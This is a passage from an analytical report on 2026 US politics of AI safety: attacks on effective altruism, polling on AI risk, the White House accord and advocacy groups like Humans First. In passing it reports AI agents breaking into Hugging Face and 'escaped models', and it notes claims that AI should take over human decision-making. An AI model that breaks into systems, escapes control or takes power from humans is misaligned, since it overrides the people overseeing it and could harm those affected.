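The memo's claim that Amodei helped to found EA contradicts the usual account of the movement's history, which begins with Ord and MacAskill in Oxford. Amodei has repeatedly said he is not a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said EA was "not a theme of the organization".

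Despite these denials, the company has ties to EA through its early investors and Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. It is fair to say that EA helped Anthropic get started, but that does not mean Anthropic's leaders want to put shrimp before families. Curi and Caputo note that the memo does not directly connect Amodei with the views it lists.

EA is also a poor explanation for the calls to slow down, because they came from people who disagreed about much else. Altman, for example, had little reason to take orders from EA, since he had tried to remove an EA-linked director from OpenAI's board in 2023 and was competing with Anthropic in 2026. The escaped models gave him an obvious reason to worry.

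The attacks drew on a dislike of EA that exists outside Trump's circle. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe "is crazy. And it's dangerous." His investment gave him a financial interest in the pace of AI development, but his remark suggests that some wealthy Democrats would welcome attacks on the movement.

### The Stanford Review's charge of coordination

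On 29 October the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed accusation that effective altruists had organised the alarm. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. He argues that a network of campaign groups, donors and researchers exploited three events: OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, an open letter from AI company employees later that month, and Coxon's resignation.

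Wang's strongest evidence concerns the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which about 1,300 employees signed. Two nonprofits with links to EA, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, provided organisational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director in 2024 and 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. But the letter's organisers openly acknowledged the nonprofits' help. Hedley also joined Longview more than a year after Bankman-Fried's foundation had stopped giving money.

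The evidence against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is weaker. Wang points out that Adler used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute and gave money to a political committee funded mainly by Public First, the election network that Anthropic supports. The institute promotes technological progress, so a job there is poor evidence of a plan to slow technology down. The donation shows that Adler and Anthropic supported the same side in an election, but not that either was directing the other.

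The timing also counts against the idea that the network manufactured the crisis. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and cited the break-in as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a revised version of his FRONTIER Act the same day. The employees published their letter on 28 July, so it cannot have prompted either bill.

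Wang notes that Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors for 2025–26 and second among Lieu's. These contributions may have bought the company some access, but Obernolte's interest in AI safety predates them. He had sought funding for the US AI Safety Institute in early 2024.

Coxon anticipated part of the charge when he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." His criticism of Anthropic would have been a damaging way to advertise the company, especially as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The safety groups did use his resignation to promote policies they already wanted, but campaigners of every kind use the news that way. Wang shows that many of the people involved knew one another and shared funders, but he would need messages or testimony from before the events to show that they had planned the alarm.

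### Public opinion in September

Nolan and Forlini suggest that the campaign backfired. They write that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have *grown*" since it began, citing a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll is unsuitable as evidence of this because of its timing. It ran from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which was from the day before Trump's "hoax" remark to Huang to the day after.

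The poll is more useful as a record of opinion at the start of the campaign. The 63% included 17% who thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% who saw a "significant" risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. 48% said AI was "good enough" and companies should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. About half thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Public First, a London firm that shares its name with the American election network, conducted the poll.

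Later polls found similar concern:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
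- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". It also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

None of these questions mentioned EA, but the Quinnipiac poll used identical wording for one question in March and September. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By that measure, opinion barely changed during a summer of AI break-ins and a month of attacks on doomers. Fear of extinction may have changed differently, since someone can expect AI to be useful at work and still think it might kill everyone.

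Voters who worry about AI do not always vote on it either. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of registered voters from late May and early June in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A politician could therefore ignore many of the voters who said they were frightened.

### Whether the campaign divided the parties

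The attacks could have worked on Republicans, who were most likely to trust the officials making them, even if they failed with the public as a whole. Republicans were less worried than Democrats in September, but the size of the gap depended on the question. The table includes YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters whose one-page summary does not name the pollster.

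| Poll and dates | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 points |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Companies should pause AI development | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 points |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
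| YouGov, 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The gap between the parties is wider in the later polls, as we would expect if the campaign was turning Republicans against AI safety. But the questions also changed. Republicans mostly agreed that AI carries some risk and that safety should come first. They differed more from Democrats when asked whether the risk was very serious or whether AI development was too fast, and that difference could have existed before September. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey from the summer found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society, but this result would not show whether they disagreed about how serious the risk was.

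Some of the division also began growing before the campaign. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Almost all of the gap came from liberals becoming more worried, whereas a successful attack on doomers should have made conservatives less worried. But conservatives might also have become more worried if their leaders had not kept dismissing the danger.

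A small effect would be hard to find even with a better series of polls. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample. If about 800 respondents were Republicans, the margin for that group would be nearly five points, and the margin for a change between two such polls would be almost seven. The campaign could therefore have turned 5% of Republicans against slowing AI down without any ordinary poll detecting it.

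Trump's approval ratings suggest that many Republicans had not adopted his position. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were unsure. The interviews took place only a day or two after the "hoax" remark, so some respondents may not have heard it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% of all adults disapproved of his handling of AI at the end of the month.

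The Democrats did not clearly benefit from this. Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that voters in a mid-September *New York Times*/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

### The administration's change of policy

Trump's policy became more cautious while the attacks on EA continued. On 29 September, about a week after the memo began circulating, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord's commitments are voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington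 Examiner reported.

In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But he had not accepted the safety movement's main demand. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

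The White House then set deadlines for carrying out the accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. SB 1047 would have required outside audits in California, but SB 53 left them out. The administration had thus asked for a measure from SB 1047, which opponents had attacked as an EA project, but with no legal penalty for companies that fail to comply.

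The attacks may have had some effect, even though the administration moved towards the people it was attacking. The escaped models, Coxon's resignation and the warnings from four of the industry's most powerful men all came shortly before the accord, and any of them could have persuaded officials to act. Trump also had an election to consider, and most adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Without the attacks on EA, the same pressures might have led to a stronger agreement or a law.

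Trump would very likely have preferred a voluntary accord even if nobody had mentioned EA. His administration had supported blocking state AI laws long before September, and he objected to regulation because of China and the economy. The attacks may have contributed by making binding rules look like a doomer demand, but they probably aren't needed to explain why the accord was voluntary. They may have been more useful in making the change of policy easier for him to defend. He had just called AI fears a hoax, and he could more comfortably ask companies to hire auditors if his officials were still denouncing the people who first proposed it.

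### Republican legislators

The campaign could have had its greatest practical effect on Republicans in Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. Any binding AI safety law he opposes would therefore need many Republican votes. Nolan and Forlini report a fear that the attacks could undo the agreement that was starting to form between the parties.

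There is little evidence so far that the attacks have reduced Republican support for AI safety bills. No Republican seems to have publicly dropped one because of its links to EA, and Curi and Caputo still described AI safety as a bipartisan concern ten days after the "hoax" remark. But Moran and Obernolte introduced their bills in July, before supporting them meant contradicting a presidential campaign against doomers, so those bills are weak evidence of what a Republican would risk afterwards. Any damage is more likely to happen out of public view, since legislators don't have to announce that they decided not to sponsor a bill, and aides who advise against one rarely explain why in public.

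Republican legislators also have to choose between their voters and their president. In the mid-September poll of likely voters, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation and 18% did the reverse, so supporting safety rules should be popular with them. But few voters choose a candidate because of AI, while an angry president can endorse an opponent in the next primary. Doug Fiefia won in Utah in June after the White House had pressed him to drop his AI bill, which suggests that a Republican can survive such pressure, although his was a state race and came before the September campaign.

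The next Congress will provide a better test. Bills that have not passed expire when it convenes in January 2027, so Moran and Obernolte will have to decide whether to reintroduce theirs. If they do, and find as many Republican co-sponsors as before, the attacks probably did little harm. If Republican support disappears while the text stays much the same, it will be worth asking those who left whether EA was the reason, or whether they thought the White House accord had made a law unnecessary.

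## Changing names, messengers and allies

AI safety advocates were trying to distance their cause from effective altruism (EA) well before the White House attacked the movement in September 2026. The field's largest funder changed its name, and some effective altruists stopped using the label. A nonprofit that had received EA money set up a campaign group that a longtime Trump supporter now leads. Critics soon found the ties to EA anyway. Some people who want much stricter AI rules have also turned against EA because they think it is too close to the AI companies.

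### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the communications director recounts that the leadership debated a change in February 2025 and showed staff the new name at a retreat in October. The new name could still look like an escape from criticism, because eight days before the change Fortune (2025) had published Open Philanthropy's reply to David Sacks's charge that EA billionaires had bought Americans' distrust of AI.

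The organisation gave three main reasons. First, it had worked mostly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and wanted to show other donors that it could work for them too. Second, people often confused it with better-known organisations. Third, "Open" referred partly to an unusual level of transparency that it had since given up. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice that "didn't scale well".

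The funding figures support the first reason. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Neither announcement mentions effective altruism. A funder seeking new billionaire donors would have had good reason both to play down an unpopular movement and not to say so, but there is no direct evidence that this was a motive.

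If the renaming was meant to escape critics, it failed. By March 2026 a hostile writer was referring to "Dustin Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving". InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks left-leaning funders, lists the old name beside the new one. It also complains that the announcement left out a related nonprofit that Tuna had formed at the end of 2024, so the renaming gave at least one critic a new reason for suspicion.

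Coefficient also stopped presenting its grants in one central database. Each fund now shows its own featured grants and names the donors who agree to be named. Some donors will prefer this, but it may make charges of secrecy harder to answer. When Politico exposed the EA-funded network in Washington in 2023, the best answer to that charge was that Open Philanthropy had published its grants to RAND.

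Individuals have changed their labels too. The forum post *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Rethink Priorities' pilot studies suggest that the public would slightly prefer the newer description. The post argues that taking this shift too far would be dangerous. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism has taken the opposite approach. He told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that the recent scrutiny is a chance to explain EA because "people are curious to learn about us now".

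### Humans First

Other advocates looked for messengers whom conservatives, parents and trade unionists already trusted. The Alliance for a Better Future launched in March 2026 with a video of parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots, according to its *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). The same month, the Future of Life Institute started an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, announced in its *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026). Steve Bannon and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, both signed a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" that came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January.

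Humans First became the most controversial of these efforts. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of its origins. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2025, and they began discussing a popular movement that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague incorporated what became Humans First. It had a left wing under Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris, and a right wing under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party leader who had helped get the permit for Trump's rally on 6 January 2021.

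One night in March, Humans First held a town hall for about 75 people in a Manhattan church. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that half an hour into the meeting, Sacks shared an essay on X that called the group a front for effective altruists. His post drew over 21 million views.

In April, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as chair. McCoy helped plan a separate organisation for the left and then departed, and Allen quit because he disliked the split. Kremer says the left and right talk to their supporters too differently to share a group. According to Transformer, the attacks over EA also played a significant part. If so, the association with EA helped break up a cross-party alliance within weeks of its launch.

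### Checking the astroturf charge

The essay Sacks shared was *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel in The Dossier. It argued that Humans First was "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy backers disguised as a spontaneous public one. Schachtel was right that CAIS founded the group. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the group's organisers, told NBC News that CAIS had incubated it and lent it money, to be repaid from donations. In August Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, but would not say how large it was.

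Schachtel also wrote that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient. The funder's own pages record three grants for general support:

- November 2022: $5,160,000, in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022).
- April 2023: $4,025,729, according to Open Philanthropy.
- October 2023: $1,866,559, in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023).

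These add up to $11.05 million. Grants for particular projects could account for the rest, so his figure is plausible. But the last payment was an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of costs as the funder withdrew. That year would have ended more than 12 months before Humans First was incorporated.

Kremer's defence is fairly convincing about money but less so about independence. She said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years, that Humans First had taken nothing from him, and that it had separated from CAIS before she joined. There is no evidence of a direct gift from Moskovitz. However, CAIS staff asked around for someone to lead the conservative half, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another AI safety group, recommended her to them. Humans First still owed CAIS money months after she became chair.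 It did not tell Transformer whether it has other funders, and because it was founded in 2026, it will probably not have to file its first annual tax return until 2027.

The Washington Examiner also wrote that the EA movement had spent billions shaping the AI debate, and quoted a conservative group's total of $5.9 billion over six years. That total includes political causes and many kinds of grantmaking. Coefficient says it has helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away a little over $4 billion since it began, for malaria vaccines, farm animals and housing as well as AI. Most of the $5.9 billion is therefore unlikely to have gone to the AI debate.

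The relaunch did not satisfy conservative critics. In June a researcher noticed in Humans First's privacy policy that the group used Action Network, an organising platform for progressives. Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, took this as a sign that the group's conservatism was fake, and called its claim to be nonpartisan a "walk-back" from its America First position. But Humans First called itself nonpartisan in March, before it adopted the America First language in April. Its use of Action Network may date from when the group had a progressive half.

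Wealthy backers can found a group that real people then join. Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people standing in heavy rain and wildfire smoke at a Humans First protest against a data centre in New Jersey. Hardly any knew much about the group beyond its name, and the local organiser had not known who Kremer was until journalists asked about her that day. Even Schachtel accepted that Bannon's doubts about AI might be genuine, and accused the organisers of exploiting such views rather than inventing them.

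### Distance and disclosure

An openly EA-backed group can lose conservatives as soon as it introduces itself. A group that keeps quiet about its backers avoids that loss until someone finds out, and then it looks deceitful as well as connected to EA. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group loses 10% of its potential supporters if it discloses the link and 25% if it hides the link and is exposed. Hiding the link then loses fewer supporters on average only if the chance of exposure is below 40%. There seems to be no experiment comparing a tie that a group announces with one that a journalist uncovers. But researchers on the right now study AI safety grants professionally, so the chance of exposure is high.

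At the Manhattan town hall, a Humans First organiser told a reporter from Spitfire News that CAIS had incubated the group, but only after the reporter asked about funding. By then Schachtel had presented the same fact as a discovery. If the group's website had mentioned CAIS from the first day, he would have had less to reveal, though he would still have disliked the group. Transformer, by contrast, discloses in the middle of its article on Humans First that Coefficient is its main funder. Readers may discount its reporting on EA for that reason, but nobody can present the link as a discovery.

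Donors sometimes want anonymity for ordinary reasons, such as to avoid requests for money from other charities. But from outside, an honest group with an anonymous donor looks the same as a dishonest one.

Kremer's political record brought Humans First some support that CAIS could hardly have won by itself. On 18 May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was already considering stricter oversight, so the signatories may have met little resistance. Trump later signed a pared-back order, which Kremer claimed as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*.

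The letter did not bring her group, Humans First, lasting access. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration, who said in August that nobody in the group had any "access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". Conservative outlets were also disavowing the group. Its EA connection gave them a reason, but it was also organising protests against data centres that the president supports, which would have annoyed the White House regardless of who founded the group.

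The old label also appeared in mainstream coverage of the group. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) introduced Humans First as a conservative group and, in the next sentence, traced it to CAIS, and CAIS to effective altruism.

### The dispute over a mass movement

In September 2025, before Humans First existed, the policy writer Anton Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular campaign would damage the existing credibility of AI safety experts and the public's unprompted support for AI safety.

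Leicht's argument about public support starts from the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws. He thinks senators listened because the opposition looked spontaneous. A politician who hears from 5,000 angry voters cares less about their votes than about the wider public mood they seem to reflect. If the politician learns that a funder organised the complaints, they are no longer much evidence of that mood, and people who would have complained anyway may lose credibility too.

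The threat to experts comes from radical flank effects. Leicht doubts that anyone could keep protesters and moderates clearly separate in AI safety, where protest groups and think tanks may share donors. He wants funders to avoid movement-building altogether.

Leicht also expects an AI safety movement to lose sight of its purpose. Useful AI rules change as the technology does, and a campaign built around pausing at the level of GPT-4 would make little sense today. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths. AI safety supporters can't see whether the risk of extinction is falling, so they have no agreed way to tell whether a new demand is better than the old one. Leicht thinks simpler grievances about jobs or technology companies would take over.

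McCoy calls this outlook a kind of "anti-politics". In an interview with Transformer in spring 2026, while he still led the left wing of Humans First, he argued that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that groups with organised supporters will shape the result. Because the industry will always have more money, he argued, safety advocates need allies who can bring votes and attend meetings. He said that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction will not bring people out to protest, but that concerns about jobs, surveillance and children might. John Sherman, the podcast host whom CAIS dropped over violent language, likewise wants "regular people" to make the case in their own communities.

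Later events gave some support to both McCoy and Leicht. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centres, after local opposition had spread across party lines. That fits McCoy's view that organised people get results. But a one-year pause on construction in one state does little to make a frontier model controllable. Humans First moved from AI safety in general towards data centres, much as Leicht would have predicted, although its May letter did ask for model testing.

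Leicht's warning about astroturf also came true, but his remedy might not have worked. Sacks was already attributing ordinary Americans' dislike of AI to EA money in November 2025, two months before Humans First was incorporated. Opponents willing to say that about a whole country do not need an incubated protest group as evidence. Leicht prefers narrow organisations with their own constituency, and his model is Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored SB 53. Yet a year later the *Stanford Review* included Encode in a supposed EA network.

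The case for relying on experts alone has weakened too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the main successes of this insider approach proved fragile: Trump revoked Biden's order, and the European Union was preparing to dilute and delay its AI Act. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US argued there for a broad movement with bipartisan messages, because he had seen climate change become a party issue in America and wanted to keep that from happening to AI safety "at all costs". By autumn 2026 the White House was trying hard to make AI safety a party issue.

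Humans in Control, another group founded in January 2026, is trying a slower version of what McCoy wanted. It trains volunteers in states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries to question candidates of both parties about AI. Its executive director, Jon Warnow, co-founded the climate group 350.org. Humans in Control talks about jobs, scams and child safety as well as catastrophe, but keeps one long-term demand, an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It says it is too early to tell whether volunteers will stay. The group will lose some conservative support by openly asking for help on EA's online forum, but doing so leaves little about its ties to EA for anyone to expose.

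### Critics who want stricter rules

The Spitfire News reporter, writing from the left, heard about CAIS at the same town hall as Sacks's attack and had almost the opposite worry. Sacks's side suspected effective altruists of using ordinary people to strangle the AI industry. The reporter recalled critics' claims that CAIS and similar groups were a "smokescreen" for regulatory capture by the largest AI companies. CAIS has disputed this, and the reporter did not fully accept it. But because suspicion also comes from the left, a conservative chair cannot solve the whole problem.

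De Simone complained in 2025 that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys" even though all of them are in the same race. Williams went much further in November 2026, arguing that EA was too close to AI companies to stop them and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. Torres expects Anthropic's planned share sale to bring EA "billions and billions of dollars". If that happens, many safety groups could depend on donors who would lose money if a strict law lowered Anthropic's value. The donors might support the law anyway, but the groups would struggle to prove that the money hadn't influenced them.

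The charge is too broad if it covers everyone with an EA connection. CAIS has one, yet its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed. The charge is more convincing as a warning about Anthropic, whose ties to EA include early investors, staff and a marriage.

People worry about handing the future over to AI partly because of utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the most wellbeing overall. Many effective altruists are sympathetic to this view. If AI systems could be happy and could far outnumber people, a strict utilitarian might prefer a future without humans. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) accuses utilitarians at AI companies of imagining a universe full of blissful AIs, and warns that they might risk human extinction to create it.

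Hendrycks directs CAIS, whose EA funding caused Humans First so much trouble. CAIS had already said in March that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". He may well mean it, since he has argued against utilitarianism on philosophical as well as public-relations grounds. Distancing himself from EA has done him little good with the right. Schachtel's followers still call CAIS an EA organisation, and the grants are still listed on the funder's website.

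On 25 November, six days after Williams's article, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story. "Some employees" could mean a handful, and expecting a handover is different from wanting one. Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, whose companies compete with Anthropic, both spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge.

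Still, the report made it awkward for anyone campaigning under a name like Humans First to ally with Anthropic. Humans First had kept its distance from the start. In March it was asking politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic. Humans in Control turns down gifts from the founders and top executives of frontier AI companies but accepts them from other employees, some of whom could become very rich when Anthropic sells its shares.
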